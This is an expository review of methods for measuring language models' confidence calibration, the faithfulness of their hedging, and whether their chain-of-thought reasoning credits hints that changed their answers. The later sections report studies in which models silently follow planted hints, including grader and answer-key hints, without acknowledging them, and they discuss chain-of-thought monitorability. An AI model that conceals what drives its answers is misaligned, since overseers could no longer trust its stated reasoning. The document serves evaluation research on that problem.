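Matching accuracy this way could hide a real difference, since it compares all the African-language questions with an unusually hard set of English ones. Grimbly also compared questions of equal English difficulty, measured by how often other models got them wrong. Between 54% and 91% of the gap remained, depending on the difficulty score and the weighting. But the models were still less accurate in the African languages at almost every difficulty level, so this comparison can't show whether their confidence was weaker or the questions were harder for them. Grimbly recommends reporting both the raw gap and the gap adjusted for difficulty.

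The raw ranking still matters to users. If a model had to keep its error rate in an African language as low as its overall error rate in English, it could answer only 7.6% of the questions. With a perfect ranking of the same answers, it could answer 50.8%. Recalibration cut the ECE from 0.43 to about 0.05 but left the share of answerable questions at about 7.5%, because it did not change the ranking.

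### Correcting for task performance

Psychologists have a similar problem when they compare people's confidence on easy and hard tasks. Signal detection theory offers a correction for tasks with two possible responses, such as deciding whether a sentence is positive or negative. Its measure of task performance is d′ ("d-prime"):

d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

Here the hit rate is the share of positive sentences that the model calls positive, and the false-alarm rate is the share of negative sentences that it calls positive. The function z converts a share into a number of standard deviations on a normal curve. With a hit rate of 0.84 and a false-alarm rate of 0.16, d′ is about 1 − (−1) = 2.

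In this theory, an ideal observer bases its confidence on all the evidence behind its choice. If it favours neither response, its AUROC is about 0.66 when d′ is 1 and about 0.80 when d′ is 2. An easier task alone can therefore raise AUROC from 0.66 to 0.80.

Meta-d′ is the d′ that an ideal observer would need to produce the observed confidence ratings. Dividing it by the actual d′ gives the M-ratio, which is 1 when the ratings reflect all the evidence behind the choice. A model with a d′ of 2 but an AUROC of 0.66 has a meta-d′ of about 1 and an M-ratio of about 0.5.

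*Measuring (some aspects of) the metacognition of AI* (Servajean and Servajean, 2026) applied this to GPT-5, DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp and Mistral-Medium on three two-choice tasks. Across the nine pairings of model and task, AUROC had a rank correlation of 0.9 with d′. Using the M-ratio instead of AUROC could reverse a comparison. Mistral's confidence when judging whether sentences were spoken or written had a lower AUROC than DeepSeek's when judging sentiment, but a higher M-ratio, because Mistral made better use of weaker evidence.

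These comparisons used 10,000 to 20,000 sentences per estimate, far more than most studies of language models have. *Measuring metacognitive performance* found that even the M-ratio depends somewhat on task performance and has poor test–retest reliability with the usual number of trials. Rahnev (2025), in *A comprehensive assessment of current methods for measuring metacognition*, tested 17 measures on human data and found that none had every desirable property.

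Dividing by d′ can make the M-ratio unstable when d′ is small. Cacioli (2026), in *Quantisation Reshapes the Metacognitive Geometry of Language Models*, ran the same Llama model on the same 3,000 trivia questions with its weights stored at two levels of numerical precision. In arts and literature, the M-ratio changed from 0.606, the lowest of four subjects, to 1.542, the highest. The two M-ratio rankings of the subjects had a correlation of 0.00, while the two AUROC rankings were identical. Some d′ values were below 0.5, and with only four subjects, neither correlation is precise.

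A more basic objection to that use of the M-ratio is that an open trivia question has no pair of possible responses from which to compute d′. Cacioli (2026) withdrew an earlier analysis for this reason in *Do LLMs Know What They Know?* For open questions, researchers have to compute both d′ and meta-d′ from the same table of confidence and correctness, so the ratio no longer compares confidence with separate evidence of task performance.

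Cacioli's replacement is normalized metacognitive information. It measures how much knowing the confidence reduces uncertainty about correctness, as a share of the original uncertainty:

metacognitive information = I(correctness; confidence) / H(correctness)

H is entropy and I is mutual information. In the running example, H is 0.971 bits. Knowing whether D stated 0.80 or 0.95 reduces this to 0.714 bits, so D scores 0.26. B and C score 0. A would score 1, but only because it never repeats a value, so each value identifies a single answer. To limit this bias, Cacioli groups confidence into eight bins and subtracts the score it gets after shuffling the confidence values. The measure works for any type of question, but it ignores direction, so confidence that is always higher on wrong answers can score as well as confidence that is higher on right ones.

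In four open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, metacognitive information based on token confidence ranged from 0.151 to 0.300 on trivia questions. The models ranked in the same order by this measure as by AUROC, both on these questions and on a second set. So far, using it instead of AUROC has not changed any conclusions. Dividing by the entropy of correctness does not remove the effect of question difficulty.

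For yes-or-no self-reports, a version of d′ can correct for a tendency to say "yes". Park, Meyerson and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models to Know What They Know*, asked models trivia questions and, in a separate prompt, whether they knew the answers. A hit is a "yes" for a question the model answers correctly, and a false alarm is a "yes" for one it gets wrong. Gemini 3 Flash's self-reports matched its results on 90.7% of questions, the highest of three commercial models, but its d′ was the lowest, at 0.68. It answered 92.7% of the questions correctly, so always saying "yes" would have matched more often.

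None of these measures can compensate for errors in the correctness labels. Earlier versions of *Do LLMs Know What They Know?* reported that less accurate models had more informative confidence, with a rank correlation of −1.00 between accuracy and informativeness. Cacioli then found that the automatic scorer had missed 53% of one model's correct answers and 26% of another's, mainly when the right name appeared inside a longer sentence. After he corrected the labels, the correlation was −0.80 on one set of questions and 0.00 on the other. Mistral's AUROC fell from 0.855 to 0.792, which moved it from first to third among the four models.

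## Measuring agreement at each level of internal confidence

A model that is confident about most of its answers can get a small average gap between expressed and internal confidence by sounding certain every time. Yona and colleagues noted this problem in 2024, when they proposed a way to measure whether a model's wording matches its internal confidence. If every answer sounds fully decisive, the average score equals the model's average confidence. On PopQA, a set of questions about often obscure people and works, the highest average confidence among the models they tested was about 0.8, so that model could score about 0.8 without ever hedging. To fix this, they gave every level of internal confidence the same weight, however many answers it contains.

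### From single claims to MFG and cMFG

A judge model first extracts each claim from a response and scores its decisiveness. Internal confidence is sampling consistency, the share of 20 new answers that the same judge classifies as not contradicting the claim. On 100 examples, confidence scores based on the judge's verdicts correlated at 0.97 with scores based on the authors' own labels.

The faithfulness of a response is 1 minus the absolute gap between decisiveness and confidence, averaged over its claims. Suppose a response makes two claims, one with a decisiveness of 1.0 and a confidence of 1.0, and the other with a decisiveness of 0.8 and a confidence of 0.6. The gaps are 0 and 0.2, which average 0.1, so the response's faithfulness is 0.90.

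Mean faithful generation (MFG) is the average faithfulness over all responses. If each response makes one claim, MFG is 1 minus the mean absolute gap. (Gani and colleagues expand MFG as "mean faithfulness gap", but a higher score is still better.) Conditional MFG (cMFG) sorts the responses into ten bins by internal confidence, averages faithfulness within each bin, and then averages the ten averages. The bins must have equal width, because if they held equal numbers of responses, cMFG would equal MFG.

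Both scores leave out refusals, which rose from 1% of responses under a plain prompt to 10% under one that asked for hedging. Although cMFG is "conditional", it doesn't control for question difficulty, which partial correlation can do, or remove one signal from another, which Kumaran's residual analysis did.

In the running example, we can treat the stated numbers as decisiveness scores. The table uses five bins of width 0.2 and skips the lowest, which is empty.

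| Internal confidence | Answers | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2–0.4 | 1 | 0.70 | 0.40 | 0.75 |
| 0.4–0.6 | 1 | 0.70 | 0.60 | 0.95 |
| 0.6–0.8 | 1 | 0.70 | 0.80 | 0.85 |
| 0.8–1.0 | 7 | 0.70 | 0.96 | 0.66 |
| MFG (mean over answers) | 10 | 0.70 | 0.85 | 0.72 |
| cMFG (mean over bins) | 10 | 0.70 | 0.69 | 0.80 |

Conditioning removes B's advantage, because B's large errors on the three least confident answers now make up three quarters of the score. But it puts C, another constant speaker, first. C ties with speaker D at a cMFG of 0.80, even though D correctly states a lower number for the four least confident answers.

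### Why a moderate constant scores well

C's success is not a quirk of this small data set. Suppose internal confidence is spread evenly from 0 to 1 and a speaker always has decisiveness d. A share d of the answers have lower confidence than d, with an average gap of d/2. The remaining share, 1 − d, have higher confidence, with an average gap of (1 − d)/2. The speaker's score is therefore

1 − (d² + (1 − d)²)/2.

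This is 0.50 for a speaker that always sounds certain (d = 1), 0.66 at d = 0.8, and 0.75 at d = 0.5. It is higher at d = 0.5 because a constant of 0.5 is never more than 0.5 away from the internal signal, while a constant of 0 or 1 can be off by as much as 1.

The papers that use these metrics give 0.5 as the score for ignoring one's own confidence. Yona and colleagues say that a model gets 0.5 by always answering decisively or by choosing a random level of decisiveness, and Liu and colleagues (2026) say that 0.5 corresponds to "random or constant" expressed confidence. When confidence is evenly spread, the calculation gives 0.5 for a speaker that is always decisive, but not for every constant level of decisiveness or for most random speakers. Decisiveness drawn evenly from 0 to 1 gives an expected score of 0.67, and a random speaker gets 0.5 only if it uses only the two extremes. The expected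 score for a speaker whose decisiveness is unrelated to its confidence ranges from 0.5 to 0.75.

Yona and colleagues (2024) tested two GPT and three Gemini models on PopQA and on Natural Questions, a set of real search queries. With the plain prompt, the models never hedged, and cMFG was between 0.52 and 0.57. An empty bottom bin could explain why these scores are slightly above 0.50, since a model that never hedges scores 0.55 if its confidence is spread evenly from 0.1 to 1.

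Prompts that asked for hedging raised the best scores to 0.63 for GPT-4 and 0.70 for Gemini Ultra, both on PopQA. But a model could get 0.66 by beginning every answer with "I think", which the judge is instructed to score at 0.8, so the increase isn't evidence that the models hedged on the right answers. Yona and colleagues also plotted decisiveness against confidence for two of the best combinations of model and prompt, and found only a weak relationship. Their conclusion that these models expressed uncertainty poorly still holds, but the plots are better evidence for it than the gap between 0.70 and 0.5.

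### How cMFG* handles a narrow range

Many models never reach low internal confidence, which leaves some of cMFG's bins empty or nearly empty. Researchers then have to skip the empty bins or invent a value for them, such as the 0.5 that Liu and colleagues describe. With ten bins and that value, a perfectly faithful model whose confidence always lies between 0.6 and 1.0 would score (4 × 1 + 6 × 0.5)/10 = 0.70 instead of 1, because six of its bins are empty.

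Gani and colleagues and Liu and colleagues both use a revised metric, cMFG*, which covers only the range that the model uses. It has four steps:

1. Sort the responses by internal confidence and divide them into bins with equal numbers of responses.
2. Average faithfulness within each bin.
3. Find each bin's width on the confidence scale. Its edges lie halfway between its outermost responses and their neighbours in the next bins, or at the lowest and highest confidence in the data.
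4. Average the bin results, weighting each by its width.

Both papers also write cMFG* as an integral that takes the expected faithfulness at each confidence level and averages it evenly from the lowest observed confidence to the highest. The binned version approximates this integral. Putting the same number of responses in each bin prevents empty bins, and weighting each bin by its width keeps a crowded part of the scale from dominating the score.

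The two versions can differ considerably when a few answers have confidence far from the rest. Suppose one of 1,000 answers has a confidence of 0.10 and the others are spread evenly from 0.70 to 1.00. The lowest of ten bins stretches from 0.10 to about 0.73 and gets 70% of the weight, although 99 of its 100 answers have a confidence of at least 0.70. An always-decisive speaker would score about 0.76 on the binned version and 0.55 on the integral from 0.10 to 1.00.

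Tied confidence scores also cause problems. With 20 samples, a single claim can have only 21 levels of sampling consistency, and many answers may have a confidence of exactly 1. If one bin contains only these answers and the next bin contains more of them, the first bin has no width and therefore no weight. If every answer has the same confidence, cMFG* is undefined.

Restricting the range also makes it easier for a speaker that always expresses the same confidence to score well. If internal confidence is spread evenly from a to b, a speaker that always states the midpoint has an average gap of (b − a)/4 and scores 1 − (b − a)/4. For a range from 0.6 to 0.9, this is 0.925. Even a speaker that always sounds certain scores 0.75 on that range.

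### Adding a constant-speaker baseline

Neither cMFG nor cMFG* has a fixed score for "no information", so a study needs to compute one from its own data. The simplest method is to score every constant from 0 to 1 on the same answers and bins, and report the best score next to the model's. The table's cMFG* scores for the running example use five bins of two answers each.

| Speaker | MFG | cMFG | cMFG* |
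|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| B | 0.85 | 0.69 | 0.71 |
| C | 0.72 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| D | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.82 |
| Best constant | 0.86 | 0.80 | 0.81 |

D beats the best constant on MFG and cMFG* but not on cMFG. The best constant is a demanding standard, because choosing it requires the whole data set, which the model doesn't have when it answers.

A second baseline shuffles the model's own decisiveness scores among its answers. Shuffling lowers D's expected cMFG from 0.80 to 0.73, which shows that D's scores were matched to the right answers. C stays at 0.80 because its decisiveness scores are all the same. But A's expected cMFG rises from 0.70 to 0.74, even though its original scores ranked all ten answers correctly. A consistently understates its confidence, and shuffling offsets this for the least confident answers by giving some of them higher scores. A study should therefore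 also report a rank correlation, since a model can fall below both baselines even when its decisiveness scores perfectly follow the order of its internal confidence.

### Three internal signals for the same reasoning

Gani and colleagues applied cMFG* to reasoning models, which write a long reasoning trace before they answer. They tested seven models, five of them trained to reason. The data sets covered competition mathematics (AIME), graduate-level questions (SuperGPQA), Humanity's Last Exam, legal tasks (LegalBench) and reasoning about stories (MuSR). The main comparison was between an 8-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 (here called R1-8B) and the 32-billion-parameter QwQ-32B. It used all five data sets, with 756 to 1,000 questions from each.

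The researchers split each trace into steps at the blank lines. A judge model scored the decisiveness of each step, and three estimators supplied its internal confidence:

- RCC (recurrent confidence chain) combines token probabilities, using the model's hidden states to find links between one step and the next. Each step's confidence is 40% new and 60% carried over from earlier steps.
- DeepConf measures how strongly the model favours one next token over the alternatives. It averages the negative log-probabilities of the five most likely tokens, divides by 8 and caps the result at 1.
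- Sampling consistency keeps the prompt and the earlier steps fixed, then samples ten continuations. Confidence is the share that a small judge model finds consistent with the original step. To save computation, the researchers checked at most 20 steps per trace.

The table shows averages over the five data sets under the plain prompt. Decisiveness averaged 0.717 for R1-8B and 0.628 for QwQ-32B.

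| Estimator | R1-8B: confidence | R1-8B: cMFG* | QwQ-32B: confidence | QwQ-32B: cMFG* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RCC | 0.730 | 0.771 | 0.813 | 0.734 |
| DeepConf | 0.766 | 0.784 | 0.694 | 0.759 |
| Sampling consistency | 0.682 | 0.660 | 0.760 | 0.674 |

R1-8B looks more faithful than QwQ-32B on every data set under both RCC and DeepConf. Under sampling consistency, QwQ-32B is ahead on four data sets and tied on the fifth. So the choice of estimator determines which model looks more faithful, even though the text and its decisiveness scores are the same. The gaps are small, especially the 0.014 difference under sampling consistency.

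Gani and colleagues attribute R1-8B's lead to its average decisiveness being closer to its average confidence. But two averages can be close without the model being more decisive at the steps where it is more confident. The Spearman correlation between decisiveness and confidence tests this more directly. Averaged over models, data sets and prompts, the correlation for whole traces was 0.631 with DeepConf and only 0.104 with sampling consistency. For single steps, it was 0.445 with DeepConf, 0.210 with RCC and 0.163 with sampling consistency. Under sampling consistency, then, cMFG* was about 0.66 even though more decisive traces had almost no tendency to be more confident.

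Much of this contrast does not show up in the cMFG* scores. R1-8B has nearly the same cMFG* with RCC and DeepConf, but the average step-level correlation is about twice as high with DeepConf as with RCC.

Some of the differences come from the estimators' scales and noise. DeepConf divides by 8, a number chosen based on the range of scores in early experiments. Dividing by 10 would lower R1-8B's average confidence from 0.77 to about 0.61, moving it from above the model's decisiveness to below it. Sampling consistency has a natural scale, but with only ten samples, sampling error lowers the score of even a perfectly faithful model.

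A LegalBench trace by QwQ-32B, with an average decisiveness of 0.565, shows how these differences affect a single text. Average confidence was 0.676 and faithfulness 0.870 under DeepConf, compared with 0.726 and 0.747 under RCC, and 0.880 and 0.615 under sampling consistency. The RCC faithfulness score is lower than the 0.839 calculated from the averages (1 − |0.565 − 0.726|), because too much decisiveness at one step doesn't cancel too little at another.

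This step-by-step scoring complicates the baseline too. The bins use a trace's average confidence, so a trace with half its steps at 0.4 and half at 1.0 goes into the same bin as one with every step at 0.7. A constant decisiveness of 0.7 matches every step of the second trace but is off by 0.3 at every step of the first. For such data, 1 − (b − a)/4 is only an upper limit on a constant speaker's score, so researchers need to compute the actual baseline from the steps.

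A model can have high sampling consistency without having considered the question well. Resampling tests whether the model would take the same next step again, so a model that keeps making the same simple mistake can score high. On one MuSR story, QwQ-32B wrote three steps, gave the wrong answer and had a sampling confidence of 1.000, while R1-8B wrote 147 steps, answered correctly and had a confidence of 0.535.

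The direction of the errors also depends on the estimator. Under RCC, confidence was higher than decisiveness in 65% of cases and lower in 27%, which suggests that the models mostly understated their confidence. Under sampling consistency, confidence was higher in 46% of cases and lower in 45%. None of the MFG metrics records direction, so researchers have to report it separately.

Measuring decisiveness adds further uncertainty. The judge's scores agreed well with human ratings on short answers, but the correlation was only 0.629 on longer texts, which are probably more like reasoning steps.

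### Does training or prompting change faithfulness?

To isolate the effect of training models to reason, Gani and colleagues compared two instruction-tuned models with versions further trained on two million reasoning traces from DeepSeek-R1. The table shows results on SuperGPQA with RCC.

| Model | Decisiveness | RCC confidence | cMFG* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, before | 0.804 | 0.841 | 0.821 |
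| Llama-3.1-8B, after | 0.463 | 0.888 | 0.529 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, before | 0.959 | 0.911 | 0.884 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, after | 0.584 | 0.925 | 0.642 |

After training, the models wrote many more expressions of hesitation and self-correction, while RCC confidence rose slightly. Gani and colleagues conclude that the models sounded more cautious without becoming less certain. The figures support this, but they don't show that the original models reported their confidence well. Before training, Qwen2.5-7B's decisiveness and internal signal were both close to the maximum, so it could have got most of its 0.884 score the way speaker B gets its high MFG, by sounding certain throughout.

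Models that behave differently can also get similar scores. On SuperGPQA with DeepConf, the full DeepSeek-R1 scored 0.769 and R1-8B scored 0.766, but the full model was less decisive and less confident.

Two prompts that asked for faithful hedging hardly changed cMFG*. For R1-8B and QwQ-32B, no score on any data set changed by more than 0.033 under any estimator. Accuracy sometimes changed much more. For example, R1-8B's accuracy on AIME rose from 0.628 to 0.772 under the prompt that described the model as precisely aware of its own uncertainty.

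Models that don't write reasoning traces responded more to such prompts. In *MetaFaith*, Liu and colleagues measured cMFG for 16 models on ten data sets. With a plain prompt that didn't ask for hedging, the models' averages ranged from 0.36 to 0.54. With the best of five prompts for each data set, including the plain one, they ranged from 0.50 to 0.62. Choosing the best prompt after seeing the results favours the models, but even then none of the 160 scores was above 0.72. If confidence were spread evenly over the scale, a model could get 0.75 by starting every answer with "the odds are about even that".

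*MetaFaith* also tested 12 more elaborate strategies, such as worked examples and step-by-step instructions, on five models and three question sets. The best strategy for each model scored between 0.64 and 0.66, up from 0.56–0.60 with a basic request. Again, adding "I think" to every answer could produce the same score. *MetaFaith*'s own method has a language model write prompts that encourage models to reflect on their confidence. It improved cMFG by up to 61%, and human annotators preferred the resulting answers in 83% of comparisons.

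The correlations in *MetaFaith* give little sign that decisiveness followed confidence. Across data sets, only two of the 16 models had a statistically significant correlation between average decisiveness and average confidence. Because these correlations are between averages, they don't show whether the models hedged on the individual answers they were less confident in.

*MetaFaith* reports some scores that are too low for a cMFG with every bin filled. If each answer makes one claim and all ten bins contain answers, cMFG can't fall below about 0.2, because an answer with middling confidence can't have a gap much larger than 0.5. Counting empty bins as 0.5 doesn't allow lower scores either. But Tulu 3 70B scored 0.13 and 0.17 on two data sets without a hedging prompt, and Gemini 2.0 Flash and GPT-4o-mini both scored 0.00 on HaluEval, a test of detecting hallucinations.

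A score of 0.13 could mean that the model was badly unfaithful at the few confidence levels it reached, or that the software counted empty bins as zero. If empty bins count as zero, a perfectly faithful model whose confidence scores all fall in one bin would get 0.10. The very low scores in *MetaFaith* after two of the factual calibration methods are ambiguous in the same way, so readers need to know how empty bins were counted before interpreting those scores.

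### When cMFG and cMFG* disagree

Liu and colleagues (2026) trained models to state a number after each sentence, using reinforcement learning that rewarded numbers close to sampling consistency. Their method, RLMF, also gives extra weight to answers for which the model correctly predicts how faithful its own numbers are. They trained on 2,000 PopQA questions and tested on the same ten data sets as *MetaFaith*. They report averages on both metrics:

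| Model and method | cMFG | cMFG* | Increase from cMFG to cMFG* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.52 | 0.60 | 0.08 |
| with MetaFaith prompt | 0.64 | 0.67 | 0.03 |
| with fine-tuning on hedged answers | 0.69 | 0.66 | −0.03 |
| with RLMF | 0.82 | 0.84 | 0.02 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.53 | 0.54 | 0.01 |
| with MetaFaith prompt | 0.51 | 0.63 | 0.12 |
| with fine-tuning on hedged answers | 0.58 | 0.67 | 0.09 |
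| with RLMF | 0.81 | 0.83 | 0.02 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.54 | 0.70 | 0.16 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.59 | 0.66 | 0.07 |
| GPT-5 | 0.51 | 0.61 | 0.10 |

RLMF, the main result, is far ahead on both metrics. Other comparisons depend on the metric, although the paper says that both give the same qualitative ordering. Gemini 3 Flash beats Gemini 3.1 Pro on cMFG but loses on cMFG*. For Llama, the MetaFaith prompt and fine-tuning on hedged answers also change order. For Qwen3-8B, the MetaFaith prompt slightly lowers cMFG but raises cMFG* by 0.09, so whether the prompt seems to work depends on the metric.

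Gemini 3.1 Pro's increase of 0.16 is the largest in the table. A narrow range of internal confidence would explain it, because cMFG would score many empty bins as 0.5 and cMFG* would exclude them. But a narrow range would also raise the score of a model that always expresses the same confidence, so the increase alone doesn't show that cMFG underestimated Gemini 3.1 Pro.

The first row of the table may contain older cMFG scores instead of cMFG* scores. On all ten data sets, the scores it gives for the original Llama model match, to two decimals, the cMFG scores that *MetaFaith* reported for that model with the best prompts. The two papers used different metrics and different judge models, so a coincidence is very unlikely. If the row does contain the older scores, the rise from 0.60 to 0.84 mixes two metrics. The improvement on cMFG, from 0.52 to 0.82, doesn't have this problem if both scores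 were computed in the same way.

RLMF's scores beat a constant speaker's if internal confidence covers most of the scale. Always stating the midpoint of the range would score below RLMF's 0.83 only if the range were wider than 0.68. Liu and colleagues provide better evidence by plotting stated confidence against internal confidence on PopQA. After RLMF, faithfulness was similar at every level of internal confidence, which a constant speaker could not achieve over a wide range. The original models did badly when internal confidence was low.

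### Do hedges have stable meanings for the model?

All these scores for wording depend on how people understand hedges. A model might use "perhaps" only when it is very confident, and a judge would call this unfaithful even if the model did it consistently. Liu and Cohan (2026) tested this possibility without scoring decisiveness in *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?* For 13 models and 11 data sets, they calculated the average sampling consistency of the sentences in which a model used each hedge. They treated the absence of a hedge as a separate marker.

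These averages predicted the confidence of new sentences with a mean error of 0.08 to 0.16 when both came from the same data set, and 0.12 to 0.29 when they came from different ones. A small error can again result from a lack of variation. Gemini 3.1 Pro had the smallest error within data sets, but its hedges also all had almost the same average confidence. The corresponding constant baseline would predict the data set's overall average confidence for every sentence.

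For most models, the order of the markers was fairly stable, and rank correlations between data sets averaged 0.68 or more. Much of this stability came from the difference between hedging and not hedging. When Liu and Cohan left out sentences without hedges, the correlation fell from 0.88 to 0.27 for Qwen3-32B and from 0.86 to 0.39 for Gemini 2.5 Flash, though it hardly changed for Qwen3-1.7B. Many models are therefore like speaker D, in that a reader can learn something about their confidence from whether they hedge, but little more from which hedge they use.

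Liu and Cohan also correlated each marker's average confidence with the model's cMFG across data sets. The average correlation ranged from −0.66 for Gemini 3 Flash to 0.68 for Qwen3-0.6B. A change in a model's cMFG between data sets therefore does not reliably indicate how the confidence behind its hedges has changed.

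## Stated reasons: how often a model credits what changed its answer

A model can state its reasons for an answer as well as its confidence in it. Reasons are harder to check, because no internal signal gives the cause of an answer the way a token probability gives its confidence. Researchers therefore supply a cause themselves by adding a hint to the prompt. They then check whether the hint changes the answer and whether the model's reasoning credits it.

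### The hint test

Chen, Benton and colleagues (2025) used a widely copied form of this test in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*:

1. Ask a multiple-choice question without a hint and record the answer.
2. Ask it again with a hint that points to a different option.
3. Keep only the cases in which the answer moved to the hinted option.
4. Count how many of these credit the hint in the chain of thought, the reasoning that the model writes before its answer.

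The resulting share is the acknowledgement rate. Chen and colleagues reported 25% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39% for DeepSeek-R1.

The changed answer is behavioural evidence that the hint mattered, but nobody observes the internal cause, and the change doesn't show how the hint worked. *Thought Branches* (2025) notes that a hint might change the reasoning at one point, early or late, or act as a slight bias that builds up without being mentioned. A changed answer also doesn't prove that the hint influenced it, because a model can answer the same question differently on two runs.

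### Switches that would have happened anyway

Suppose 100 answers switch to the hinted option and the model's reasoning credits the hint in 40 of them, an acknowledgement rate of 40%. If 20 of the 100 would have switched without the hint, and all 40 acknowledgements are among the other 80, the rate for switches the hint caused is 50%. A model can therefore get a lower acknowledgement rate just because its answers vary more from run to run.

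Chen and colleagues correct for this by dividing the rate by α, the estimated share of switches that the hint caused, and capping the result at 1, as Luo, Nahian and colleagues (2026) explain in *A Removal Based Approach to Improve LLM Faithfulness at Test-Time*. In the example, α would be 0.8.

Estimating α requires assuming that chance switches spread evenly over the options, according to *hint based cot faithfulness evals still mostly work*, a replication on thirty models by the AI safety organisation Redwood Research. With four options, a changed answer can move to the hinted option or to one of two others. If 40 answers moved to those two, about 20 of the moves to the hinted option were probably chance as well. The cap on the corrected rate matters when the uncorrected rate is high. If 90 of the 100 switches to the hinted option credited the hint, the corrected rate would be 0.9/0.8,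 or 1.125. Some chance switches must then have credited the hint too, so the correction no longer fits the data.

The even-spread assumption fails when the hint points to the right answer. The test uses such hints only on questions that the model got wrong, and a model that tries again often gets the question right without the hint. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did so about 15% of the time and Claude Opus 4.1 about 31%. In the Redwood replication, all thirty models acknowledged wrong hints more often than right ones, with a median gap of 34 percentage points. Dropping every question that a model got right in any of five attempts without a hint cut the gap to 19 points, but it remained in all thirty models.

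Other studies reduce chance switches through their design. *CRoS* (2026) uses only wrong hints and questions that the model answers correctly without a hint, and makes the questions open-ended so that the model is unlikely to guess the hinted answer. *How Much Do You Trust A Dog?* (2026) runs each question hundreds of times with and without the hint and measures the shift in the log-odds of the hinted option. Telling a Qwen model that a professor thinks an option is wrong lowered that option's log-odds by 3.1 on average, enough to reduce a probability of 50% to about 4%. This method also detects influence on questions where a single pair of runs would show no switch.

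### What a rate among switches leaves out

The acknowledgement rate does not rise when a model resists hints. When Luo and colleagues told Qwen3.5-9B to ignore any opinion the user expressed, its rate fell from 0.225 to 0.019. They also correlated how much each part of the prompt affected the answer with how often the reasoning credited that part, and this correlation rose from 0.274 to 0.475. To detect the opposite case, a model that credits every hint regardless of its effect, a test must include answers that the hints did not influence.

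So a study should also report how often the model follows hints. Dhoot, Hao and Roe (2026), in *CoTs remain monitorable when being unfaithful requires computation*, found no significant correlation across eleven models between how often a model followed simple hints and how often it concealed using them. Gemini 3 Flash followed hints most often and GPT-5.5 concealed them most often, but each had a moderate rate on the other measure.

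Their combined measure is the share of all questions on which the model silently follows the hint, minus the share on which it picks the same option without a hint. If the 100 switches in the example came from 500 questions, the 60 silent ones would make up 12%, and subtracting a baseline of 4% would leave 8%. For simple hints, the eleven models ranged from 3% to 38%. The combined measure is more useful than the acknowledgement rate for estimating how often hidden influence occurs in practice, but a low value may mean only that the model rarely follows hints.

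### One set of transcripts, three rates

The rate also depends on who or what decides whether the reasoning credits the hint. Young (2026), in *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure*, tested this on 12 open-weight reasoning models and 498 exam questions. Each hint pointed to a wrong answer, and there were five types:

- Sycophancy: an expert professor believes this is the answer.
- Consistency: the model chose this answer in an earlier conversation.
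- Metadata: tags around the question contain an answer key.
- Grader: the automatic grading system expects this answer.
- Unethical: someone got the answer through unauthorized access to the answer key.

The hints moved 10,276 answers to the hinted option. Young applied three classifiers to the reasoning in each case. The first used 38 text patterns, such as mentions of a professor suggesting something. The second, the pipeline, accepted every pattern match and sent the remaining cases to three language models, which decided by majority vote. The third was a single judge, Claude Sonnet 4.

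| Model | Switches | Patterns | Pipeline | Sonnet judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale | 899 | 94.4% | 97.6% | 89.9% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 769 | 78.4% | 94.7% | 84.9% |
| OLMo-3.1-32B | 997 | 66.5% | 71.9% | 81.0% |
| Step-3.5-Flash | 750 | 93.2% | 96.0% | 75.3% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 1,193 | 91.6% | 94.8% | 74.8% |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 554 | 85.5% | 91.2% | 73.1% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 1,308 | 97.5% | 98.9% | 68.3% |
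| ERNIE-4.5-21B | 900 | 67.6% | 75.1% | 62.8% |
| Nemotron-Nano-9B | 732 | 37.5% | 67.4% | 60.9% |
| OLMo-3-7B | 580 | 70.9% | 80.2% | 56.9% |
| QwQ-32B | 982 | 55.1% | 66.5% | 56.3% |
| Seed-1.6-Flash | 612 | 26.5% | 37.1% | 39.7% |
| All | 10,276 | 74.4% | 82.6% | 69.7% |

Qwen3.5-27B ranks first under the pipeline and seventh under the Sonnet judge, while OLMo-3.1-32B rises from ninth to third. The two rankings have a Spearman correlation of 0.67, with a 95% interval from 0.16 to 0.90.

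The overall figure for the patterns, 74.4%, is doubtful because the weighted average of the paper's rates by hint type is 81.9%. The pipeline and Sonnet figures are consistent across both breakdowns, so comparisons between those two are safer.

Even with a single classifier, a model's overall rate depends on which hints it follows. By the Sonnet judge's labels, the models credited 79.4% of the unethical hints they followed, but only 35.5% of the consistency hints. A model with exactly these rates would have an overall rate of 75% if unethical hints caused 90% of its switches and consistency hints caused the rest, but 57% if each type caused half. Giving each hint type equal weight in the average removes this difference.

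Young did not correct for chance switches, and ran each question only once without a hint. Setting the sampling temperature to zero should make answers repeatable, but the Redwood replication got highly variable answers from DeepSeek-R1 at that setting. Some of the 10,276 switches may therefore have been unrelated to the hint.

DeepSeek-R1's 74.8% is far above the 39% that Chen and colleagues reported. In *Lie to Me*, a companion paper, Young (2026) suggests that the gap is due to more explicit hints, a different version of the model and a broader judging standard. The Redwood replication supports the explanation about the judging standard. When judging R1's transcripts, Claude Opus 4.8 found much more acknowledgement than Chen and colleagues had, while the older Claude 3 Opus, using the same prompt, came close to their published figure.

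### Mentioning a hint and depending on it

Much of the disagreement arises because the patterns only require the reasoning to mention the hint, while the Sonnet judge requires it to present the hint as a reason for the answer. In Young's example, a model writes that the professor suggested B, analyses the chemistry, and concludes that it also arrives at B. The patterns detect the mention, but the judge classifies the analysis as independent and does not count the hint as credited.

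The pipeline mixes the criteria. It counts any mention that matches a pattern, but its three language models, like the Sonnet judge, have to assess whether the answer depends on the hint. The Sonnet judge gives a higher rate than the pipeline only for metadata hints (69.9% against 60.4%). In Young's example, a model calls an answer consistent with the "expected format", which the judge counted as an indirect reference to the metadata. That seems a weak basis for saying the model credited the hint.

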